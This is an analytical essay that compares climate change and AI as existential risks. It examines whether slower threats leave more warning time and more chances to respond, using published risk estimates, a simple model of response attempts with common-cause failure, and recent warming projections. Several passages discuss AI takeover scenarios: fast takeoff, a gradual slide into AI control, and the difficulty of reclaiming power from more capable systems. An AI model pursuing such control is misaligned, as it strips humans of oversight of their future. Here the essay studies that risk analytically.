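# Speed of onset and time to respond in comparing climate and AI catastrophe

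## The argument that slow threats are easier to survive

Some of the best-known estimates rate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as far more likely than climate change to end humanity or permanently ruin its future. One reason people give for this ranking is speed. Severe warming would develop over decades to centuries, while some AI scenarios go from ordinary capability to a loss of human control within months or a few years. A slow danger seems to give people time to notice it, respond and correct their mistakes.

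An existential catastrophe is extinction, meaning the death of all humans, or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) dates the academic study of such catastrophes to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sorts them in *The Precipice* (2020) into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives in some terrible and permanent form. These categories matter when comparing fast and slow threats, because a threat has to act faster than every group of survivors can respond if it is to kill everyone, while a permanent dystopia could arrive gradually and without causing any deaths.

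Climate sensitivity is the eventual global warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. If nothing else changed, the doubling would add about 1.2°C, as Ord explains in his talk *The Precipice Revisited*, but feedbacks from water vapour and clouds make the actual figure higher and hard to estimate precisely. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, while a slow one lasts years or decades.

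### The premises

People who appeal to speed seldom write the whole argument out. In full it goes roughly like this:

1. Severe warming is slow: it takes decades to centuries.
2. A slow threat leaves time, and repeated chances, to act against it.
3. Each chance that people actually use lowers the probability that the threat ends in extinction.
4. AI may leave few such chances, or none.
5. So, other things being equal, climate change deserves the lower estimate.

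Repeated chances matter in this argument because societies normally learn from their failures. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity has done very well by trial and error, examining each failure and building the political will to do better, but that this method can't work for existential catastrophes because there is no next time. A slow threat partly restores the method, because people can learn from its early stages, provided those stages do enough harm to be noticed but not so much that it is already too late.

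Time can make severe warming less likely, because governments and companies cut emissions before the worst arrives. It can also make a given amount of warming less deadly, because people move, build, and breed new crops. It helps to ask which of these effects an argument relies on, because only an argument based on adaptation can hold if climate policy fails completely.

The argument's weakest assumption is probably that people will use the extra chances to respond that a slow threat gives them. A chance doesn't reduce the risk if everyone ignores it. Covid is a recent example. Ord describes it as a warning shot, a smaller disaster that revealed a larger danger while there was still time to act. He reports that biosecurity specialists expected a burst of panic spending followed by neglect, but the burst never came, and spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain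 and worse in the United States. The value of having several chances also depends on whether they fail independently or all for the same reason, such as a lasting political deadlock.

The conclusion is also modest. The slower threat should get the lower risk estimate if the two are alike in every other respect, which they plainly are not, and the argument does not establish how much lower that estimate should be.

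### The estimates

Comparisons usually start with Ord's estimates from 2020. In *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next 100 years at one in six, a figure cited in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book. He put the chance from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 and the chance from "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals diverge from human ones, at about 1 in 10.

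John Halstead, who wrote a long report on climate change as background research for the book *What We Owe the Future*, arrived at lower climate figures in 2022. Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction, from causes such as heat and crop failure, and struggled to get any of them to give a risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe, which comes mainly through war between great powers, was also about 1 in 100,000, and Halstead struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000.

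| Estimate | Outcome | Risk horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020), climate change | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord (2020), unaligned AI | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | About 1 in 10 |
| Halstead (2022), direct effects of climate change | Extinction | All future time | Hard to raise above 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead (2022), indirect effects of climate change | Existential catastrophe | None specified | About 1 in 100,000; hard to raise above 1 in 1,000 |

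The rows do not all measure the same thing. Halstead's direct figure covers only extinction, while Ord's covers existential catastrophe, which is broader. That makes Halstead's figure lower, but it also covers a far longer period, which should make it higher. It is still at least a hundred times lower than Ord's. The narrower outcome could explain part of that gap, but Halstead's best guess for the indirect route, which uses the broader outcome, is also a hundred times lower than Ord's figure.

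Ord's estimates of the risk from AI and climate change differ by a factor of 100. He warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If both errors narrowed the gap, AI would still be about eleven times as risky as climate change; if both widened it, AI would be 900 times as risky. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA, a forum writer, found a factor of three surprisingly small and thought that uncertainty over whole orders of magnitude might remain appropriate even after a decade of work. That seems right for AI in particular, where there is no track record to check against. But an estimate of 1 in 10 can be wrong by a factor of 100 only if it is too high, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

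Halstead's report gives no probability of its own for AI, but it cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers whose median answers implied about a 4% chance of human extinction from AI by the end of the century. That is about 4,000 times a direct climate risk of 1 in 100,000. The difference in speed therefore has to help explain a gap of a hundredfold or several thousandfold, depending on whose estimates a reader uses.

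### Why the climate figures are low

Most of the case against direct extinction from warming is physical and would hold at almost any speed, so the slow pace of warming is not the main reason Halstead's numbers are low.

The supply of fossil fuel limits how much warming is possible. Some earlier work assumed 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon in fossil fuels, but Halstead puts the recoverable amount at 1 to 3 trillion. Burning all of it would most likely produce 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. That would be horrifying, but the most plausible route from there to extinction is a runaway greenhouse, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. On Halstead's reading of the models, this needs carbon dioxide above at least 3,000 parts per million. The level in 2022 was about 415, and the recoverable fuel cannot supply the difference. The Earth's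 past also suggests that warming on this scale would not cause a runaway, since the planet has several times been more than 17°C warmer than now without one that killed all life. Periods of rapid warming before the Cretaceous did coincide with ecological disaster, and Halstead discusses the possibility that this resulted from geography and ecology peculiar to those times.

Time does matter to the argument about food. Halstead expects average food consumption per person to be higher than today's even at 4°C of warming, because farm productivity will keep improving, and that takes decades. If the same 4°C arrived in a single year, the ceiling on recoverable carbon would be the same, but the argument about food would fail, since nobody can breed a new wheat variety and plant it across a continent before the next harvest.

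Slowness has also helped with emissions. Halstead writes that current policy once seemed to imply 4°C of warming and by 2022 implied about 2.7°C, while the chance of 6°C had dropped from more than 10% to well below 1%. Cleaner technology and climate policy produced part of that improvement, so governments and firms did reduce the danger by changing what they were doing in response to new evidence.

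The rest of the improvement, which Ord separates from the effect of lower emissions, came from better knowledge. When he wrote his book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave climate sensitivity a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. That left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher value, which Ord says accounted for much of the existential risk. The panel has since narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C and considers it 95% likely that the true value is below 5°C. Unlike lower emissions, which reduced the risk, the narrower range showed that the risk had been lower all along. Slow onset helped here too, since a fast threat would have arrived before the science improved. But it helped only to a limited extent, because the old range had hardly changed in forty years of research.

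Ord's reasons for a higher figure than Halstead's have little to do with speed either. He told Fitch that he had expected to rule out a runaway greenhouse immediately, but the good papers he found against it did not settle the question. A related "moist greenhouse", with warming of tens of degrees, was also hard to exclude. He could see no clear mechanism by which even very severe warming would cause immediate extinction or the collapse of civilisation, yet he thought nobody could be more than about 99% sure of surviving it. The two seem to disagree mainly about how far to trust the models. Most of Halstead's reasons for a low number, and Ord's reason for not going too low, would still apply whether or not one accepted the timing argument.

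Neither of them thinks the direct effects are the only danger. Ord told Fitch that climate change matters more as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely or weakens the response to them, than as a direct threat. The slowness of warming is less comforting for this indirect risk, because a century of quarrels over who should cut emissions could leave governments less able to deal with a fast threat.

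### How people use the timing argument

The most complete version of this argument comes from a comment in a 2025 forum discussion of Halstead's report. The commenter argued that warming could cause extinction only by changing the climate so fast that no population anywhere could adapt or invent a way to cope. Ten thousand people surviving in a few enclaves would be enough to prevent extinction, even if their lives were miserable for a thousand years. Humans already live in an enormous range of environments, and they invent quickly under pressure. The commenter also thought that within about a century technology would let people live without depending on the climate, so nearly all the remaining danger lay in something drastic happening within a few decades.

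The commenter's example of something drastic was a huge release of methane from frozen deposits under the sea over just a few years, which could happen only if scientists were wrong to reject that possibility. The example fits the argument, since someone who thinks climate change is survivable because it is slow should worry most about fast versions of it. The commenter was between 99.9% and 99.99% confident that climate change would not cause extinction, which leaves a risk of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Surprisingly, that is ten to a hundred times Halstead's figure for the direct risk. Another participant doubted that this sort of reasoning could support confidence above 99.9%.

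The argument has two weaknesses, both of which the commenter partly concedes. First, it assumes that technology keeps advancing as the damage grows, "barring another collapse", and the commenter omitted wars over resources fought with nuclear or biological weapons from the climate account. Second, it addresses only extinction. If ten thousand people survived in enclaves, humanity would not be extinct, but the outcome might still be an existential catastrophe if their descendants could never rebuild.

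Other well-known arguments about timing concern which threat to work on first, rather than which is easier to survive. In chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, Ord moves from the size of the risks to their priority. SuperSummary's study guide to the book reports that he advises prioritising risks that are immediate, abrupt and not preceded by smaller incidents. AI could meet all three conditions, whereas climate change fits the last two poorly, since heatwaves and floods have served as warnings for years.

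This is sensible advice about where to put effort. If a danger gives warning, many more people will work on it later, so those who worry early can do more good by working on a sudden one. But it does not follow that the sudden danger is more probable. *A Critique of The Precipice*, which four writers produced for a red-teaming challenge, objects that Ord never explains how to combine such tests with the raw probabilities. It gives the example of two people who disagree about priorities: one puts AI first because it has the highest probability and is sharp, and the other puts nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would leave humanity more exposed to other risks. The chapter gives them no way to settle the disagreement. Readers also risk counting the same fact twice. If they have already lowered their climate estimate because there is time to respond, they need a further reason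 to lower climate's priority again for not being sudden.

A more recent scheme, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), ranks AI risks separately on urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time is left for effective intervention. Consequences include reach, duration and reversibility. The rankings are qualitative, with no thresholds, and neither scale is a probability.

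Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the comparison that reached the largest audience. In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, he told Reuters that he did not want to devalue climate change but that AI "might end up being more urgent". Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, sets out his reasons, and speed of onset is not prominent among them. Hinton thought the danger was close, which is a claim about when it begins, not how quickly it unfolds. He also said that the remedy for climate change is obvious ("just stop burning carbon"), while for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". Not knowing the remedy would be a problem even if the threat were slow, because most of the warning time could be spent looking for one.

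Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, focuses on speed when comparing the two risks. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he argues that denial of climate change has already caused dangerous delays and that denial of AI risk may leave less room for error. He compares climate change to a soft, or slow, takeoff, with temperatures rising a few degrees over a hundred years. The equivalent of a hard, or fast, takeoff would be a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

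The comparison makes the harm much larger as well as much faster, and a rise of 100 degrees would be lethal at almost any speed. A fairer test of speed would compare the deaths from 4°C of warming in a week with the deaths from the same warming over a century. The faster warming would probably kill many more people, though it is far from obvious that it would kill everyone. Yampolskiy calls a hard takeoff likely, but his case for preparing does not depend on that. He lists "we will have time to prepare" among the standard objections to worrying about AI, and answers that nobody knows the actual speed and that it is prudent to be ready for the worst case. That is a reasonable rule for preparation, but an estimate of probability also has to give weight to the slower cases.

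### Two doubts

A slow process can pass its point of no return long before the severe harm arrives, and the argument depends on how much time people have before that point. Sea level shows how long the delay can be. Halstead's most likely estimate on current policy is a rise of 75 centimetres this century and 10 metres over 10,000 years. The rise lasts so long because the carbon dioxide that causes it stays in the air. Nobody expects rising seas to kill everyone, but if a deadlier part of the climate system behaved the same way, people could spend decades believing they could still change an outcome that was already fixed.

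The other doubt is that AI may not need to be fast to be fatal. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the conventional picture, an abrupt and decisive event caused by a superintelligent system, with a gradual accumulation of smaller harms that eventually crosses a critical threshold. Ord mentions "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand over an ever larger share of power, but MichaelA could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI includes it. If slow routes make up a good part of that estimate, speed cannot separate that part from climate change, and something else must explain the higher number. Perhaps it is the missing remedy that worries Hinton, or the difficulty of taking power back from systems more capable than the people who gave it to them.

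## Defining the time available to respond

The useful measure of a threat's speed is its warning time, the period from the first recognisable sign to the point of no return, after which no available action can prevent the catastrophe. Warning time can be much shorter than the onset, which runs from the same first sign to severe harm. Two years of warning is plenty for a fault that engineers can repair in a month but too little for one that takes a decade, so the comparison also needs a response time, the period a society needs to notice the threat, agree on an action and make it work.

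### What "slow" can mean

People who call a threat slow may mean that it will start late, develop gradually, give long warning, be reversible, or be revealed by smaller accidents along the way. Warming has most of these properties to some degree, which is perhaps why people who argue from speed rarely distinguish between them, but other threats have one without the rest.

A large earthquake may not strike a particular city for another eighty years, but seismologists can't forecast the day, and residents will have only seconds to respond when it comes. They can still use the eighty years to build stronger houses, but they would have to act on the general hazard, with no sign that this earthquake is coming. Astronomers might find a comet on a collision course decades ahead. The time until onset and the warning time would then both be long, but the onset would not be gradual, because all the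 harm would arrive on one day.

Rabies has a point of no return that comes before the visible harm. After a bite, the virus usually takes weeks or months to reach the brain, and prompt vaccination almost always stops it. By the time the patient feels ill, the disease is nearly always fatal. Someone who notices the bite has weeks of warning, but someone who is bitten by a bat while asleep and never finds out has none, even though the disease moves just as slowly.

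Reversibility is also separate from speed of onset. A power grid failure can black out a country in minutes, but engineers usually restore power within days, whereas a species can take a century to die out and nobody can bring it back. An existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition, so only the earlier stages of the threats compared here can be reversible. Speed of onset also doesn't determine whether there will be warning shots. The cables of a bridge may corrode for forty years without a small collapse to alert anybody, while governments have had several false alarms to learn from about nuclear war, which could begin within the hour.

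### Slow-onset and rapid-onset hazards

Disaster researchers have argued about speed of onset for longer than people who study existential risk. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) publishes the standard terms. In its *Definition* of a disaster, slow-onset disasters emerge gradually, such as drought, sea-level rise and epidemic disease. Sudden-onset disasters follow a hazardous event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly", such as an earthquake or a chemical explosion, though an event can be one without the other, as the comet example shows. If an epidemic that spreads over several months has a slow onset, then so does a fast AI takeoff that lasts six months. The labels suit emergency services, which respond within hours or days, but they would not suit treaty negotiations, which take much longer.

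*Slow-onset disaster* (Sawalha, 2024) goes further and defines such disasters by a slower pace that leaves time to prepare and "ultimately improves chances of survival". This definition assumes the conclusion of the timing argument, but whether people survive slow disasters more often is an empirical question.

Months of warning do not guarantee a response. The Climate and Migration Coalition contrasts Typhoon Haiyan with the 2011 drought in the Horn of Africa. Forecasters recognised Haiyan as one of the most powerful typhoons on record only hours before it hit the Philippines, where it killed 6,000 people within hours. Early warning systems forecast the drought 11 months ahead, but it still contributed to a famine in Somalia that killed about a quarter of a million people. Somalia was also at war, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of speed.

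Staupe-Delgado (2019), in *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*, a background paper for the UN, argues that slow disasters are easier to manage in theory, but that authorities often ignore them while the damage builds, sometimes irreversibly, until they become emergencies. This is partly because harm spread thinly over a wide area looks less severe, so politicians gain little by acting on it. Slow disasters also often fall outside the remit of the agencies that specialise in disasters. Evidence on speed itself is limited. *Progress, traditions and future directions in research on disasters involving slow-onset hazards*, a review of the field, found a great need for research on onset speed, including tests of whether existing theories of disaster management apply to slow hazards.

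A slow onset may give people more opportunities to act while making them less likely to take any particular one.

### Counting the attempts

A simple model separates those two effects. Let the number of attempts, n, be the warning time divided by the response time, rounded down. With 45 years of warning and a response time of 20 years, a society gets two attempts, and the remaining five years are too short for a third. If the warning time is shorter than the response time, n is zero and the catastrophe happens.

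Suppose next that each attempt fails with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is then qⁿ. If q is 0.5, ten attempts will all fail only about once in a thousand times. People feel that a threat lasting a century must be survivable because it leaves time for many attempts.

Backup systems can fail together. A power station may have many reliable emergency generators and still lose nearly all of them at once, as Fukushima did in the 2011 tsunami. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe such events as multiple failures with a shared cause and warn that they can undo the benefit of having backups. The nuclear industry has had guidance on modelling these failures since 1975. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for commercial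 nuclear plants still treat them as important contributors to risk.

For a society, a common-cause failure is a single cause, such as lasting political deadlock, that makes every attempt to respond fail. Give it a probability c. With probability c everything fails, however many attempts there are. With probability 1 − c the common cause is absent and the attempts are independent again. The total chance of failure is

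c + (1 − c)qⁿ

The table uses q = 0.5 throughout.

| Attempts | All fail, no common cause | All fail, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.100 |

If the attempts have no common cause of failure, ten attempts instead of one make failure about 500 times less likely. If they have a common cause, the chance of failure falls only by a factor of five and a half, from 0.55 to about 0.10, and more attempts cannot bring it below 0.1.

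Correlation between the attempts therefore matters more than their number once there are several. Going from ten attempts to twenty removes less than 1% of the remaining risk, while halving c at ten attempts removes about half of it. With only one attempt, a society gains far more from adding a second, which lowers the risk from 0.55 to 0.325, than from removing the common cause, which lowers it to 0.5. In this example, removing the common cause helps more than adding another attempt once there are three.

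Even a small common cause can have this effect. Many engineers use a related method, the beta-factor model, which attributes a fixed share of each component's failures, called beta, to shared causes. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say it is the de facto choice because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. In the example above, the common cause accounts for about 18% of the failures of a single attempt (0.1 out of 0.55), but 99% of the cases where all ten attempts fail.

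Engineers can estimate beta from records of pump and valve failures, but nobody has such records for civilisations, so any values of q and c are judgements. Ord told Fitch that accurately estimating even a one-in-a-hundred chance might take at least a thousand trials, and that for existential risks people have to reason from whatever evidence they have.

Uncertainty about a problem's difficulty makes failures correlated across attempts, even without a deadlock or other shared event. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be fairly easy, with q = 0.2, or hard, with q = 0.8, and nobody knows which. A single attempt still fails half the time on average. But a hard problem is hard on every attempt, so the chance that ten attempts all fail is 5.4%, more than fifty times the figure for a known q of 0.5.

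The formula hides one advantage of slow threats, which is that c depends on the warning time. To block every response, a common cause has to last for the whole warning time. A hostile government in power for four years could block every response to a danger with two years of warning, but could hardly do so for one with a hundred. If a deadlock lasts twenty years and each attempt takes ten, a society with a century of warning loses two of its ten attempts, and the chance that the other eight all fail is still only 0.4%. Fewer things last a century than last two years, so c should usually be lower for slow threats. How much lower depends on the cause, since governments change but the incentive to let other countries pay for a shared problem may well last the whole century.

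q can also change. It falls if people learn from each failure. It rises if the easy measures go first or the damage uses up the resources for later attempts, and it may be high from the start if Staupe-Delgado is right that slow harm attracts little attention. If slowness gives a society ten attempts but raises q from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that all ten fail is 35% even if the failures have no common cause, which is not much better than the 50% chance of failure with a single attempt at the original q.

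Dividing one period by the other also assumes that attempts come one after another, but societies try several things at once. Parallel attempts raise n without requiring more warning time, so a fast threat might allow more attempts than the formula suggests. However, parallel attempts probably share more causes of failure than successive ones, because the same governments make them based on the same mistaken theories.

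### State risks and transition risks

The model assumes that the catastrophe will not happen until the warning time runs out, but an asteroid could strike sooner. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, without any effort to deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from passing into a new condition, and its total does not generally depend on how long the passage takes. The distinction seems to originate with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Climate writers use "transition risk" differently. Dessler (2026), for example, uses it to mean the economic and social risks of moving to a low-carbon economy.

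The total danger from a state risk grows the longer a society is exposed to it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) expresses this through the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time. The probability of surviving to a given date is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the hazard up to then. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, and it approaches certainty if the hazard never falls. A society that made ten attempts of ten years each, and succeeded only on the last, would have faced a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over that time. The long-run remedy in the paper's model is to leave the dangerous condition sooner. In one illustration, with a hazard of 0.1% a year and a long-term survival probability of about 65%, jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that probability by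 about 0.7 percentage points.

A transition risk spikes at or just after an event and then stops growing, so the useful time to respond comes before the event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a risk of this kind. McAleese guessed that such an AI would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022, and that each further year of research on giving AI the right goals would lower this by about one percentage point. A year's delay would add only about 0.0001% of risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes. On those guesses, delay is an easy choice if natural hazards are the only other danger, but a harder one once risks from other technologies are included.

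Whether a faster passage is more dangerous overall depends partly on how sharply the yearly danger rises with speed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly danger rises with the speed of technological development raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger in each year and halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. If it is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly danger, and the total doubles. If it is below 1, going faster lowers the total. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is more dangerous than a slow one is therefore assuming either a power above 1 or a response that cannot keep up.

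The second assumption is the one that matters for warning time, and their model leaves it out. The model includes a planner who sets the best available safety policy at every moment, so the response time is zero. With such a planner, once safety measures are under way, a brief acceleration can reduce the total risk even when the power is somewhat above 1, because greater danger immediately brings stricter policy. They accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their results. By December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) were describing the risk-minimising growth rate as typically positive and possibly high. That may be right for a planner who responds without delay, but it is weak evidence about governments that need years to pass a law.

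Many threats are both state risks and transition risks. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but it left behind arsenals whose danger has risen and fallen with politics ever since. Warming may be similar, since people would have to live in a hotter world for many generations. AI is purely a transition risk only if surviving the transition ends the danger. McAleese assumes that it does, since a superintelligent AI with the right goals could eliminate all later risks. If powerful systems remained dangerous after the takeoff and had to be managed year after year, AI would be a state risk too.

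### The risk horizon

A probability of catastrophe needs a risk horizon, which is the period it covers. Ord's estimates, for example, cover 100 years. Suppose that emissions this century started an unstoppable process that would kill the last humans in 300 years. An estimate of the chance of extinction in the next 100 years would leave this out, even though the point of no return and every chance to prevent extinction fell within that period.

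The answer is less clear for existential catastrophe in the broader sense. One could argue that humanity loses its potential when the outcome becomes unavoidable, not when the last person dies. On that reading, a 100-year estimate should include the 300-year process. Forecasters seldom explain which date they mean, and for a threat as slow as warming, the choice could change the estimate considerably.

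A short horizon makes slow threats look less dangerous for a reason unrelated to time to respond. Suppose two threats each have a 1% chance of becoming unstoppable this century, spread evenly over the years. One kills everybody within days of that point, and the other takes 60 years. An estimate that counts only extinctions completed within 100 years puts the fast threat at about 1%. It puts the slow one at 0.4%, because the threat must become unstoppable in the first 40 years for the extinction to count. If the slow threat took 300 years, the estimate would be zero. People were equally likely to prevent either threat, so the whole difference comes from the cut-off.

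Halstead's estimate for the direct effects of climate change covers all future time. This removes the cut-off but makes the estimate depend on what people will be able to do in the year 3000. A very low all-time figure also makes sense only if something ends the danger, because a state risk that stayed at 1 in 1,000 per century would reach nearly 10% over 10,000 years. The limited supply of fossil fuel might end the danger from warming.

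### Common mistakes

Most errors in reasoning about time to respond leave a visible trace in the argument:

- Timing the harm instead of the point of no return. The deadline comes from a forecast of damage, such as the temperature in 2100, and nobody has asked when the last useful decision falls. Famine relief has suffered from this. One of the UN's conditions for declaring a famine is a death rate above two per 10,000 people a day, so an agency that waits for the declaration has waited for people to die.
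- Treating a late start as warning. The argument runs "that is fifty years away" but does not name any sign that would prompt action, or say when it would appear.
- Comparing years with years. "Decades against months" has no response time on either side. Ten years of warning allow five attempts if each takes two years and none if each takes twelve.
- Multiplying failures together as though they were independent. The usual trace is a tiny final probability built from several moderate ones, with no discussion of what could make them all fail at once.
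- Comparing different periods or outcomes. Two percentages stand side by side without dates, or one covers extinction and the other any existential catastrophe.
- Counting the response twice. Someone takes a published estimate and lowers it because there is still time to act, without checking whether the forecaster had already done so. Ord had: as McAleese points out, the 10% for AI already assumes that people will make serious efforts to reduce the danger, and without them McAleese would expect it to be far higher.

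## Estimating how quickly severe warming could arrive

Warming lags behind the carbon dioxide that causes it because the ocean heats up slowly. Extra carbon dioxide traps energy, and the planet warms until it again sends as much energy to space as it receives. Until then, the deep ocean draws heat away from the surface, keeping the air cooler than it will eventually be.

### The delay in the ocean

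Roe and Bauman (2012), in *Climate sensitivity*, calculated how much this delay slows the arrival of very high temperatures. They were responding to economists, notably Martin Weitzman, who thought the small chance of an extremely high climate sensitivity might be the main argument for climate policy.

Feedbacks determine the sensitivity. Suppose every degree of warming causes a further f degrees, for example because warmer air holds more water vapour. A doubling of carbon dioxide then eventually produces

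1.2°C ÷ (1 − f)

where 1.2°C is the warming without feedbacks. Roe and Bauman's central value for f is 0.65, which gives 3.4°C. A value of 0.91 gives about 13°C, and at 1 the formula has no finite answer, because each degree brings on another whole degree.

A planet with strong feedbacks sheds extra heat less effectively, so it takes longer to reach a stable temperature. The time it needs, t, is roughly proportional to its sensitivity, S, multiplied by the depth of water that has to warm. Heat takes roughly four times as long to reach twice the depth in the ocean, so that depth grows with √t. If t is proportional to S√t, it is proportional to S². A planet with a sensitivity of 1.5°C might complete about 63% of its warming in 50 years. With a sensitivity ten times higher, 15°C, the same share would take 5,000 years. The real ocean is more complicated, but Roe and Bauman report that models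 with more realistic circulation show the same basic pattern.

They then doubled the carbon dioxide instantly in a simple climate model and tracked the temperature for a wide range of feedbacks. In their most extreme case, the three-sigma path, f is 1.04, which is three standard deviations above its central value and has only about a 1 in 740 chance of being exceeded. Warming on this path would eventually run away, which they say climate scientists consider vanishingly unlikely. Even so, it takes about 250 years to reach 6°C. The median path stays below 3°C for a thousand years.

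This rules out a sudden catastrophe from a doubling of carbon dioxide, even with high climate sensitivity, at least if feedbacks stay constant. It doesn't rule out fast warming from much higher emissions. A doubling traps about 4 extra watts per square metre. In a second scenario, emissions grow unchecked until the extra energy reaches about 8 watts per square metre in 2100. Median warming by that year is 4°C, with a three-sigma range of about 3°C to 8°C. How soon very high temperatures arrive therefore depends heavily on how much fossil fuel people burn.

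The model also keeps most of the cooling effect of air pollution. Particles from burning fuel reflect sunlight and mask some of the warming, though nobody knows exactly how much. The more warming they mask, the higher the sensitivity must be to explain the warming so far. Particles fall out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, so cleaner air can quickly expose the masked warming, especially if sensitivity is high. Roe and Bauman use a central estimate of 1.3 watts per square metre for this masking, about a third of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Removing all of it would probably add less than a degree over a few decades.

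### Current projections

Some of that hidden warming is already appearing. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C per decade (range 0.2°C to 0.4°C). That rate matches the highest in the instrumental record. They attribute it to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker cooling from particles.

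Other recent estimates are higher. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the solar cycle from five temperature datasets and found warming of about 0.35°C per decade since 2015, compared with just under 0.2°C from 1970 to 2015 (*Global Warming Accelerates Sharply, New Study Finds*, 2026). Sinclair (2026), in *Big if True*, quotes another paper that found 0.40°C per decade for 2011–2025, but is cautious about it because those years follow a lull in warming and include the large El Niño of 2015–16. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler thought it might take 30 years of data to be sure of an acceleration. Foster and Rahmstorf's method partly addresses the El Niño problem, but ten years is still a short record.

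The usual reference for warming over the rest of the century is the annual *Emissions Gap Report* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). In the October 2026 edition, current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming this century and more afterwards, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). The figure falls to 2.6°C if governments deliver their national pledges, and to 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. In earlier editions, warming had about a two-in-three chance of staying below such figures, so somewhat higher warming is quite possible.

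Projected warming under countries' pledges has risen within a year from the 2.3°C to 2.5°C given in *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the new edition, mainly blames policy reversals in the United States. The projection under current policies is still 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C in 2024. That figure also depends on the method used. *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate UNEP report, published seven weeks earlier, that gave 2.6°C.

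Halstead's 2022 estimate of 2.7°C was much the same, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. The newer projections don't clearly overturn those odds, but the recent pace of warming is a reason to wonder whether 5% is too low. To end the century at 2.8°C, the world would have to warm by an average of only 0.19°C per decade from now on, slower than any of the recent estimates of the current rate. Warming hasn't started to slow yet, but it could fall to that rate because emissions have been growing more slowly. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives average growth of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% since 2016.

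Researchers also disagree about how strongly the planet responds. They often compare estimates of the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. It is lower than climate sensitivity because the ocean hasn't finished warming. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues included the record heat of 2023 and 2024 and still estimated about 1.8°C, with future warming in the low to middle part of the models' range. *Recent temperature and energy imbalance trends point to higher estimates*, from a team at ETH Zurich, gives 1.9°C to 2.6°C. The team argues that natural variability made earlier estimates too low, and that the high-sensitivity models are becoming harder to rule out entirely.

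The middle of the Zurich range is 25% above 1.8°C. Scaling up UNEP's 2.8°C by the same proportion gives 3.5°C, and using the top of the range gives about 4°C. This crude calculation probably overstates the effect, because it also scales up the warming so far, which has been measured. Warming by 2100 could still be roughly a degree higher than UNEP's figure, which would cause a great deal of suffering but would not come near the temperatures that could threaten everyone.

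The planet's heating also responds slowly to emissions cuts. Forster and colleagues found that Earth's energy imbalance, the energy it receives minus the energy it sends back to space, has more than doubled since 1976–1995. According to *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance*, this heating rate is very unlikely to start falling before the early 2040s, even with low emissions. That is more than ten years later than the unadjusted model projections implied.

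### The limits of heat tolerance

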